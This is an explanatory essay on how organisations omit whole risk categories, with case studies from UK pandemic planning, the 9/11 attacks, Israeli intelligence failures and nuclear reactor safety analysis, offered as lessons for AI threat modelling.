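# How organisations miss entire risk categories, and what that implies for AI threat modelling

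## What it means for a risk category to be missing

Risk management is the practice of working out in advance what could harm an organisation, or the people its work affects, and doing something about it. A bank, a hospital or a government ministry usually does this by listing the events it fears, rating them, and making somebody responsible for each. Companies that build advanced AI systems now do much the same when they decide which dangers to test a new model for.

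Such a list can rate risks wrongly, or it can lack a whole *risk category*, a class of harmful events that share a cause or mechanism, such as pandemics or employee theft. Some of the worst losses organisations have suffered came from categories missing from their lists. Such omissions are hard to spot beforehand, because the list looks the same whether a danger was overlooked or does not exist.

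### Registers, taxonomies and threat models

A *risk register* is the list of risks an organisation maintains, usually with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and planned responses for each. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, quotes the international standards body's definition of a register as a "record of information about identified risks". Because the definition covers only identified risks, a register can faultlessly record every risk its makers identified and still lack a category.

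Here is a small invented register, for a museum in an old building beside a river.

| Category | Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Faulty wiring ignites the basement store at night | Low | High | Yearly wiring inspection, sprinklers | Buildings manager |
| Theft | Burglars break in after closing and empty a display case | Medium | High | Alarms, night guard | Head of security |
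| Flood | The river rises over two days of heavy rain | Low | High | Carry the basement collection to the top floor | Collections manager |
| Computer failure | The ticketing system goes down on a busy weekend | Medium | Low | Paper tickets | Office manager |

A *risk taxonomy* is a set of categories for sorting risks, and people often use it to search for risks too. Carr, Konda and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute made one for software projects in *Taxonomy-Based Risk Identification* (1993). It has three classes: the engineering of the product, the environment it is developed in, and outside constraints such as contracts. They divided the classes into elements and the elements into attributes, then wrote interview questions for each attribute. An interviewer who works through the questions will cover the whole taxonomy, but has no prepared question for a category that the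 taxonomy lacks. Partly for that reason, the method lets the conversation go beyond the prepared questions.

A *threat model* is a structured account of who or what could cause harm through a system, how, and with what result. Quinn and colleagues describe a "risk scenario" with much the same parts. In their example, a construction crew cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, which disconnects a data centre and leaves an enterprise without its financial systems. For an AI model, the account might describe a criminal who uses the model's skill at finding software flaws to steal bank records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes threat modelling as a common element of *frontier safety frameworks*. In these published policies, AI developers explain how they will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from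 their most capable models. A threat model contains far more detail than a row in a register, but somebody still has to choose which threats to model, and those choices amount to another list.

### Omission and underrating

Suppose the museum's wiring is in far worse condition than anyone there believes. The likelihood of fire should then be rated "high", and the museum may lose its building because the rating is too low. But the risk register still has a row for fire, which the buildings manager owns. An electrician visits every year, and the manager can use the findings to correct the rating.

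Now suppose a curator is selling coins out of the storeroom. The register has a row for burglars and none for staff. Nobody owns the risk or has a budget for it, nobody checks the coin trays against the catalogue, and nobody has decided what would count as a warning sign. This is an *omission*, the absence of a whole category, rather than a listed risk rated too low. Routine reviews may correct the rating of a listed risk, but organisations often discover an omitted one only through the loss itself.

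*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A category missed during planning or identification never reaches the people who estimate likelihoods, decide how much risk to accept and pay for safeguards, so good work at those later stages does not make up for the omission. A category's absence from the list is also weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when teams probe AI systems for flaws and find no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when the testers have limited access or resources.

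The distinction between omitting a risk and underrating it is less clear when people consider an event and dismiss it. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association guide to which the risk researcher Terje Aven was a main contributor, gives a real example. Until about 1960, the accepted view was that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but they had used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open air. A plant operator who held the old view could have left open-air explosions off the risk register, which would be an omission, or entered them with a probability near zero, which would be an underrating. The operator would be equally wrong either way, but an entry would give someone an occasion to re-examine the experiments.

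### Four ways to be missing

The names below are working labels, and the risk literature has no agreed set. They sort omissions by what the people who made the list knew and what they did with that knowledge.

An *unimagined* risk is one that nobody had thought of when the list was made. Say the museum buys new display cases, and their lining gives off a vapour that corrodes bronze, an effect that no chemist has described and no museum has experienced. The managers could not have looked it up or asked an expert who already knew. Carr and colleagues draw a further distinction between unknown risks, which would surface if staff had the right opportunity, cues and information, and unknowable ones, which nobody could foresee even in principle. The bronze problem may be unknown rather than unknowable, because a chemist given an afternoon to think about new plastics and old metal might have predicted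 it.

The curator's thefts are different, because two storeroom assistants have noticed gaps in the coin trays. The managers who wrote the register never asked them, and the assistants did not want to accuse a superior. That makes insider theft an *unshared* risk, known to some people but not to those who wrote the register. Carr and colleagues' method assumes that technical staff generally know a project's risks, though often only as a doubt or an uneasy feeling, and that these risks are poorly communicated. They say the most common reason is that customers, managers and developers are reluctant to accept that risk is always present and can be dealt with. They drew this from their work with government and industry and did not measure it. A post on the research blog i2Insights, *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, describes some habits that hide such knowledge,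 including punishing people who report bad news, covering up failures and making topics taboo.

A surveyor has also told the museum's board that the east wing is sinking and will probably crack within fifteen years. The board believes this, but the register covers only the next three years, so the sinking wing is not on it. This is an *excluded* risk, meaning one that the list's makers knew about but left out under a rule, here one about time horizon. Other rules concern scope, ownership or the evidence that an entry needs. Exclusion is often sensible, since nobody can use a list of everything. US federal guidance, which Quinn and colleagues quote, defines the "risk profile" that goes to senior leaders as an inventory of the most significant risks "versus a complete inventory". The danger is that readers mistake the short list for the full one, or that no other list includes the excluded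 risks. People also set the rules early. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage, before anyone has looked for risks, already determines which kinds of impact will get emphasis.

The last label, *misrepresented*, covers risks that seem to be present but are included only through a scenario that differs from them in ways that matter for preparation. The museum's "flood" category has a row, an owner and a plan, but the plan assumes two days' warning and water that comes from below. If a water tank in the attic bursts one night, there is no warning, and the plan would move the collection to the top floor, directly under the tank. British pandemic planning before 2020, which focused on influenza, is a much-discussed possible example.

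### Why the route matters

A day of brainstorming might turn up the museum's corroding bronze, but the extra imagination people tend to call for after a bad surprise would help much less with the rest of the list. The managers might think of insider theft, but they would learn more, and sooner, by talking privately with the storeroom assistants. If someone named the sinking wing, the three-year rule would still exclude it, so the board has to change the rule or open a second list for slow dangers. The managers would probably see "Flood" on the page and move on without considering other water risks. They need a second scenario, written by someone who asks how water could reach the collection without the river.

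One route can also lead to another. If the board excludes the sinking wing for ten years, the excluded risk will become an unshared one, because the people who read the surveyor's report will retire and their successors will never have heard of it.

### The known/unknown matrix

At a press briefing in February 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, distinguished known knowns, known unknowns, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". Engineers were already familiar with these terms in the 1950s, according to *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). Writers on risk have since turned the remark into a grid with two axes, typically awareness of a risk and understanding of it. The grid adds a fourth box, the unknown known, which Rumsfeld did not mention that day.

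Faulkner and colleagues point out that an unknown is always a gap in a particular person's knowledge, and they separate two errors that the grid treats as one. A European roulette wheel has the numbers 0 to 36, and an American wheel adds a 00. A gambler who has never heard of American wheels cannot imagine 00. Another gambler, who knows both kinds, can imagine 00 but wrongly rules it out after mistaking the American wheel on the table for a European one. The first gambler needs to learn that American wheels exist, while the second only needs to check which wheel is on the table.

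Unimagined risks correspond to unknown unknowns if nobody else knows of them either. Unshared risks correspond to unknown knowns as Aven (2015) uses the term in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, for cases where "we do not have the knowledge but others do", though other authors use it differently. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 standardised AI safety tests into the grid and counted 170 for known knowns, 33 for known unknowns, 5 for unknown knowns and 2 for unknown unknowns. Their unknown knowns include distribution shift, the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Machine-learning researchers have documented it thoroughly, but safety tests seldom cover it.

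The matrix has no box for excluded risks. The museum's board knows about and understands the sinking wing, which makes it a known known, but it is still not on the register. The matrix classifies risks by what people know, whereas people write a register under rules, so it can omit a danger that everyone knows about. Misrepresented risks don't fit the matrix either. The managers know about water damage in general, but their plan covers only one form of it.

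### How finely to divide

A risk category can be missing only at a given level of detail. The register has a row for theft but none for theft by employees, so whether the curator's theft was missing depends on how finely one divides the risks. With fine enough divisions every event is missing, since no register has a row for the sale of Roman coins by a curator with gambling debts. A single entry for "serious loss of objects" would leave nothing missing, because it would cover the burglar, the curator, the river and the tank, but the staff could not act on it.

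Risk categories can also become broader as information moves up an organisation. Quinn and colleagues describe categories as a way to consolidate entries that share a theme, which helps when an enterprise combines the registers of its parts. If the storeroom had kept its own register with a row for staff theft, the enterprise could have merged that row into "Theft" before reporting to the board. After a disaster, managers could easily argue that the broad heading covered the risk, and critics could just as easily argue that the narrow one was missing.

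A more useful test is whether the entry would have led to the right preparation if its owner had carried it out in full. Alarms and a night guard don't stop a curator with a key, so theft by employees was a missing category. The scenario also leaves out burglars who come through the roof instead of the door, but alarms and a guard are a reasonable defence against them, so they were not a missing category. The test also suggests splitting a category only when the split changes what people should do.

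The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a blowout at an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, is a harder case. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association considers a blowout an obvious event to include in any risk analysis, and says the surprise was the combination of failures. People misjudged the results of pressure tests and missed log data showing that fluid was entering the well, the diverter system could not divert the gas, and the cutting valve in the blowout preventer failed to seal the well. By the test, blowouts were not a missing category, because the well had a blowout preventer, which is the right kind of equipment. "Several safeguards fail together" might have been a missing category, because it would have called for different work, such as checking whether a single mistake could defeat more than one barrier.

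Whoever applies the test knows how things turned out, and may read more or less into an old entry than its writers did. It is safer to judge by the scenario and responses as written before the event. The answer can also be partial. For example, a photographic catalogue that the museum made for fire insurance would help it notice missing coins. Nobody can apply the test to events that have not happened yet, so it cannot show that a list is complete, which is a problem with its own literature.

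### The evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on how organisations miss risk categories and what might help. Public inquiries can call witnesses and read internal papers, so they can help establish who knew of a danger and how it stayed off the list. Old risk registers and forecasts allow a rougher check, across more cases, of how often the events that happened had been listed. Theoretical work addresses whether anyone could know that a list is complete. Psychologists have tested whether people notice what a list leaves out, and whether group exercises help, such as the pre-mortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Engineers have compared what different methods of *hazard analysis*, systematic procedures for finding the ways a system could cause harm, find and miss when applied to the same system. The other three kinds of evidence concern AI. Published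 taxonomies, tests and company frameworks show which categories developers cover, and records of AI incidents can show harms that fell outside the tests of the time. Red-team exercises, in which people or software attack a system to find its weaknesses, can show whether an open-ended search finds kinds of failure that nobody had named.

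## Inquiries into intelligence and pandemic failures

The public record is much fuller for some failures than for others. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, drew on more than 200 witness statements and over 18,000 documents. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had similar access. Israel was surprised by attacks in 1973 and 2023, and much of the public evidence about the 2023 failure comes from leaks to the press.

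### British pandemic planning before 2020

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British officials rated pandemic influenza the most serious civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a briefing on his first day put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a bad one at 750,000.

The main list was the National Risk Assessment, a classified document that a Cabinet Office unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, compiled with other departments. Since 2008 the government has also released a public version, the National Risk Register. The secretariat grouped similar risks rather than trying to list every one, and gave each group one "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of what could happen. Each scenario had to represent the consequences of its group and meet a minimum likelihood, which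 in 2014 and 2016 was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years.

There were two scenarios for human infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other emerging disease. Hallett compares the numbers in three editions, where "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

| Edition | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
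|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In February 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that an outbreak of an emerging disease was "likely", but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The department then based its scenario solely on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003 without becoming a pandemic. This led to the low entry of about 200 deaths, and Hallett calls the choice of SARS a significant error.

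The two entries also called for different kinds of preparation. For influenza, planners assumed that mass infection was inevitable and prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. For an emerging disease, the assumption in the 2019 edition was that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. Covid-19 required testing, tracing and isolation for a disease that spread on the scale of influenza, and neither entry would have led its owner to build that capacity. The list therefore misrepresented the risk of a coronavirus pandemic, even though it included infectious disease twice.

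Some of the planned responses may not even have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, but the government never produced one. The Inquiry received only two interim plans, which public health agencies had written in 2003 and 2014, and Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

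The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not provide an independent check either, because they largely copied the UK assessment. Scottish officials replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh Government used the phrase "disruption event" for every kind of civil emergency in its 2019 corporate register. Andrew Goodall, its most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the risks had been "too generalised" and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

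Because planners assumed that infection was inevitable, they also missed another category of risk, harm from the government's own countermeasures. They did not expect to suppress a pandemic, so they had no reason to ask what would happen if ministers closed schools and businesses. Hallett describes the "stay at home" order of March 2020 as "hitherto unimaginable", so its side effects are the closest this case comes to an unimagined risk. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in July 2019 that the assessment did not capture well how one risk can set off or amplify another, but he was making a general point about method and did not mention lockdowns.

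Several government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation. Hallett disagrees, because recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is. She criticises officials for treating the influenza scenario as representative of every pandemic.

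Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, replied that nobody could plan for everything and that the unit lacked the staff to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. The system relied instead on general capabilities that officials could adapt. This is a fair defence of a short list, but it also shows that a large pandemic other than influenza was partly an excluded risk. The rule of roughly one scenario per risk saved work but left no place for it.

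### Unknown pathogens in the 2026 register

Officials had begun to change the pandemic entry before the Inquiry held its first hearing. *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), a chapter of the classified 2022 assessment that the Inquiry later released, describes the new entry as "a more generic scenario rather than focussing on a single disease". In the 2023 public register, the Cabinet Office still based its worst case on a respiratory disease, which experts thought the most likely cause of a pandemic. It added that planning covered as-yet unidentified pathogens and four other routes of transmission.

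Hallett recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios altogether. In its formal response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not rely on one scenario alone, and said that departments already had to generate several. But it still considers a reasonable worst case the right benchmark for building general response capabilities. According to a progress update (UK Government, 2025), expert panels were challenging the assessments by July 2025, and a review of the whole method was due to begin late that year.

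The UK Government published the latest edition of the public list, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July 2026. In the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials say they now prioritise planning for future pandemics, including "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet known. They put the likelihood of such a pandemic at 5–25% over the next five years, the period used for non-malicious risks, and its impact in the highest of five bands.

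Disease X is a *catch-all category*, an entry that stands for all causes not listed by name. It corrects the particular mistake of 2019, because readers can no longer conclude that only influenza causes large pandemics. It is less clear whether it will lead to the right preparation. The scenario assumes that half the population falls ill, as the old influenza scenario did, although the guide notes that the true share could be higher or lower. A disease that infected far fewer people but killed most of them would need different hospitals, stockpiles and rules.

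A month earlier, another part of government, the UK Health Security Agency, had decided to leave disease X out of its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) because its analysts did not think their method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. The assessment lists an influenza pandemic and a novel coronavirus pandemic separately. The analysts expect a real disease X to resemble one of their scenarios, though they say nobody can guarantee it. British planners made a similar assumption before 2020, when they treated influenza as representative of all pandemics.

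A risk register can also omit pandemics because of its scope. In March 2026, the board of NHS England, which runs the English health service, noticed that one of its registers included cyber risk but not pandemic risk, according to NHS England's *Risk management*. The explanation was that the national register covers risks to the whole country, while NHS England's registers focus on the organisation itself. That division is reasonable if staff who prepare for emergencies work from the national register, as NHS England says they do.

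### Aircraft as weapons before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four American airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, names failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It also shows that quite a few officials had imagined something like the attack, although people often remember the failure of imagination.

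Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, led an exercise in 1998 in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but they would need the president to authorise rules for using force and had no procedure for asking. The exercise ended without a clear solution. That same year, intelligence agencies received an uncorroborated report of a Libyan plan to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. A trial lawyer at the Justice Department also wrote an analysis of the legal issues in shooting down an aircraft, apparently without being asked.

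In August 1999, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways al-Qaeda might seize a plane. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not negotiate the release of prisoners, which the analysts took to be the group's key goal. They underrated the risk because they thought of it as the familiar kind of hijacking, in which the hijackers want hostages.

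Military planners made a similar mistake. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which guards the continent's airspace, ran exercises against aircraft used as weapons, but assumed that they would come from overseas and leave time to intercept them. For one exercise, someone proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from abroad would hit the Pentagon. Planners rejected it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. The planes hijacked on 11 September 2001 had taken off from American airports.

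Other information was not shared. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after his behaviour at a Minnesota flight school aroused suspicion. The head of the CIA heard about the case within weeks, but the acting director of the FBI did not learn of it until 11 September.

American intelligence agencies already had methods for warning of surprise attack, which they had developed over the decades after Pearl Harbor, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission reduces these methods to four steps and considers what each might have produced if applied to attacks using aircraft.

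1. Analysts think through how an enemy could launch a surprise attack. The Counterterrorist Center, which had taken over responsibility for terrorism warnings, never did this for hijacked aircraft. The commissioners believe that looking at the problem from al-Qaeda's side would soon have revealed a constraint, the need for a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die.
2. Analysts identify signs that would give such an attack away. Here one sign might have been suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators.
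3. Agencies collect information about those signs. Nobody had set this as a task, so a July 2001 FBI report about possible terrorists in flight training in Arizona had no effect on warning. Nor did a briefing to CIA leaders on Moussaoui's arrest, headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly".
4. Governments put defences in place, or at least something that would give earlier warning. No agency systematically examined the defences inside an aircraft, or those against one that terrorists controlled.

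The commissioners found that analysts regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not to other ways it might attack. They wrote that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

Staffing and the division of responsibilities explain part of the failure. The centre had 30 to 40 analysts, who mostly worked on questions about collecting intelligence. In July 2001 it set up a new branch for strategic assessment, and the branch's head started work on 10 September. The aviation regulator reacted to specific, credible threats and left broader warning to others, but no other agency had taken responsibility for vulnerabilities inside the country. Several of the people involved had already thought of the scenario, but none of them had the job of working out its implications, so a call for more imagination would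 have been the wrong remedy for most of them.

### Israel in 1973 and 2023

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Israeli military intelligence had seen troops gathering but interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis came to call this assumption "the Conception". The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame on the analysts' stubborn attachment to it.

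War with Egypt was on Israel's list, but the Conception described a war in which Egypt needed to overcome the Israeli air force. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had chosen a more limited war, in which Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land that their anti-aircraft missiles could protect. The analysts were waiting for Egypt to acquire weapons that this plan did not require, so the attack was a misrepresented risk.

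One reform that followed was a devil's-advocate unit within military intelligence, whose staff argue against the prevailing assessment. Its Hebrew nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, comes from an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The 9/11 commissioners regretted that the Counterterrorist Center had not studied hijackings from the enemy's side. Israel was surprised again in 2023 even though it had a standing unit for challenging its assumptions.

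On 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, crossed into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 250. Israeli commanders had generally believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted quiet. *Early Warning Revisited* (2025), a study in an Israel Defense Forces publication, partly blames commanders and intelligence officers for failing to notice that their ideas about Hamas and deterrence were going out of date.

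The devil's-advocate unit did challenge that belief. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by Israel's Channel 12, the unit's head warned four times in the weeks before the attack. The officer sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and repeated the warning in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia.

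This account rests on a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when the warnings looked prescient and the officer had good reason to mention them. Still, the officer gave dates for the notes and said they had gone to decision-makers throughout the army and the government, so many people could have contradicted a false claim.

As reported, the notes concerned whether Hamas would act and did not describe how, but other officers had information about that. On 19 September the army's Gaza Division circulated a memo on Hamas drills for a large cross-border attack and for taking at least 200 hostages. At least some senior intelligence officials in the Southern Command saw it, according to JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan to take 200*. Meanwhile, the worst case under consideration was a few dozen attackers entering at three points, according to the Israeli broadcaster Kan, cited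 by Nordot (2024). Like the British entry for 200 deaths, that scenario described the right kind of event at far too small a scale.

Not everyone accepts that Israel had a warning. According to *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard*, a preliminary academic analysis, there was "no concrete warning". The unit's notes are compatible with that claim if "concrete" means a date, a place and a method, but the memo is harder to reconcile with it if the press accounts are accurate. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office has also pointed to four intelligence letters he received between March and July 2023. According to the office, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the letters mention Hamas twice, both times to say that it did not want to attack.

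The 2023 case is strong evidence that a standing challenge function is not enough. The unit challenged the right assumption and reached the right readers, but the assessment did not change. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) attributes the failure to warn partly to the suppression of dissent. If Channel 12's account is correct, though, the unit's dissent circulated freely. Its readers may have discounted it because disagreeing was the unit's job, and they apparently did not have to say what evidence would change their minds.

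The evidence does not show that the unit was useless, because nobody has published a count of how often it raised false alarms or improved an assessment. If most of its objections were mistaken, a busy general had some reason to give the September notes little weight. The UK Government planned to have its own red-team capability by autumn 2026 to test plans for national risks. Controlled trials of devil's advocacy can show whether such exercises change people's judgements, but the Israeli case suggests also asking what officials are required to do after a red team objects.

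### How far to trust inquiries

The people who wrote these accounts all knew what had happened. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter separated *signals*, information that points to an attack that is actually coming, from *noise*, the much larger mass of information that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. American officials had plenty of signals before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, but they also had a lot of evidence for attacks in other places. The 9/11 Commission quotes Wohlstetter's observation that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear".

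A list of ignored warnings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many other warnings arrived at the same time. Clarke told the commissioners that there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. Anyone who received them all would have struggled to pick out the few about suicide hijackings, and could not have acted on every warning.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how learning an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants in one experiment read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group received no ending, and each of four other groups read a different ending, presented as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Readers without an ending put the chance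 of a British victory at about one in three, while those told that the British had won put it above one half. The ending people read also changed which facts they considered relevant.

In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they had not known it, or to predict the answers of others who had not. They still overestimated how predictable the outcome had been. The 9/11 commissioners describe trying to guard against hindsight, but Fischhoff's results suggest that such efforts give limited protection. The conclusions most vulnerable to this bias are judgements of foreseeability, such as Hallett's on a coronavirus pandemic, and claims about what an analysis would have found, such as the commissioners' view that studying al-Qaeda's options would soon have drawn attention to pilots.

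Inquiries also study failures almost exclusively. Suppose 100 health ministries each plan for a single pandemic scenario, and five cope badly when a pandemic comes. Inquiries in those five countries would all find the single scenario and might well blame it. Inquiries in the other 95 would find it too, but nobody would hold them. Researchers need complete risk lists and records of what happened afterwards to estimate how often lists miss categories, or whether a planning habit makes omissions more likely. Those records need to include lesser surprises, such as the 2010 volcanic ash cloud, which was not on the UK register.

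Inquiries are good at establishing what people wrote down beforehand. One authentic document is enough to refute the claim that nobody had thought of a danger, even if an inquiry examines few disasters. The figures in the British assessments and the 1999 aviation paper date from before the events, so hindsight could not have shaped them. They support the conclusion that someone had already imagined the main danger in both cases.

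This kind of evidence can also be given too much weight. Large bureaucracies produce so much speculation that investigators could probably find an early mention of almost any disaster, so a passing mention is weak evidence that planners should have prepared. Clarke credited Tom Clancy's thrillers, more than intelligence warnings, with making the danger from aircraft seem real.

Documents in which officials explain why they set a danger aside are more useful, because readers can test the reasons against what was known at the time. The aviation analysts dismissed suicide hijackings because dead hijackers cannot bargain. But by 1999 suicide truck bombings were a familiar tactic of al-Qaeda and other groups, and those bombers had not been trying to bargain, so the analysts' reasoning was weak even without hindsight.

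## Inquiries into engineering accidents

Engineers who assess a reactor or an aircraft usually leave a more detailed record than pandemic planners or intelligence analysts. They write down which failures they considered, how likely they thought each was, and what they assumed about other equipment and its operators. Investigators can therefore often find the exact step at which a danger dropped out of the analysis. Sometimes a rule about scope excluded it. In other cases, engineers had assumed that safeguards would fail independently or that people would respond in a particular way.

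### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the plan as the first of its kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator, published the final *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400.

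Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A *fault tree* starts with a failed safeguard and traces the failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused it. The team multiplied the probabilities along each path, then added the results for the paths that ended in a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

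Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but thought the original team had greatly understated the uncertainty. For example, the team had studied only two reactors in detail, then extended the results to 98 others without widening the margin of error.

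The team could not calculate every possible accident sequence because there were far too many, so it selected a fairly small number that seemed to matter. It concluded that small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error contributed substantially to the risk, and that fires and earthquakes contributed almost nothing. For human error, it estimated how often people fail at particular tasks, using figures from other industries or expert opinion where reactor data were scarce. After studying other experts' comments on the study, the reviewers, Lewis and colleagues, were not convinced that fires and earthquakes were negligible. They also found that the team had dealt inadequately with safeguards that fail together.

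### Common-cause failure

In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several safeguards. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together one time in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a flood in the room they share, they will fail together about one time in 10,000, or about 100 times as often.

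| | Two pumps both fail | Three pumps all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| One failure in ten disables every pump | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A third pump makes the system 1,000 times safer in the first row but hardly any safer in the second. Engineers who test one pump at a time cannot tell which row applies to their system, because each pump fails once in 1,000 demands in both.

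Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and sometimes compromised by taking the geometric mean of the probability under full independence (the lower limit) and under complete dependence (the upper limit). For the two pumps, the limits are 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the estimate is about 1 in 32,000. Lewis and colleagues called the model arbitrary. It uses no information about what the pumps share, and in the flooded-room example its estimate is about three times too low.

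The order in which the team worked was a more serious problem. According to Lewis and colleagues, the team allowed for common causes only in event trees it had already selected for other reasons. If analysts discard every sequence rarer than 1 in 100,000 and assume that the pumps fail independently, a sequence that needs both pumps to fail looks like a one-in-a-million event. They therefore discard it before anyone asks whether the pumps share a room. The independence assumption leads them to omit the sequence from the analysis as well as underestimate its probability.

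### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around electrical cables. The fire spread through cables that served many safety systems, disabling all the emergency core cooling at one reactor and most of it at another (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). At the worst point, five and a half hours in, operators had lost control of all eleven valves that kept the pressure low. Their only source of cooling water was a pump meant for a different job and too small to use for long. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

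The plant's builders had broken safety rules that required them to keep the cables of backup systems apart so that one fire could not destroy them all. An analyst working from the drawings would have assumed the backup systems were more independent than they were.

The WASH-1400 team added an analysis of the fire to an appendix, and put the chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt at 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether that was right but objected to part of the reasoning. Four of the valves had failed after five and a half hours. To estimate how likely an earlier failure had been, the team used a standard formula for random breakdowns, with five and a half hours as the average time to failure, which gives a 63% chance. But the valves ran on compressed air and stopped when it ran out. The reviewers pointed out that the same formula would give a car that had just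 gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

According to the reviewers, WASH-1400 did not convey that fire was an important way for an accident to start. The team had considered fire, but not as a single cause that defeats many safeguards, which makes this a misrepresented risk.

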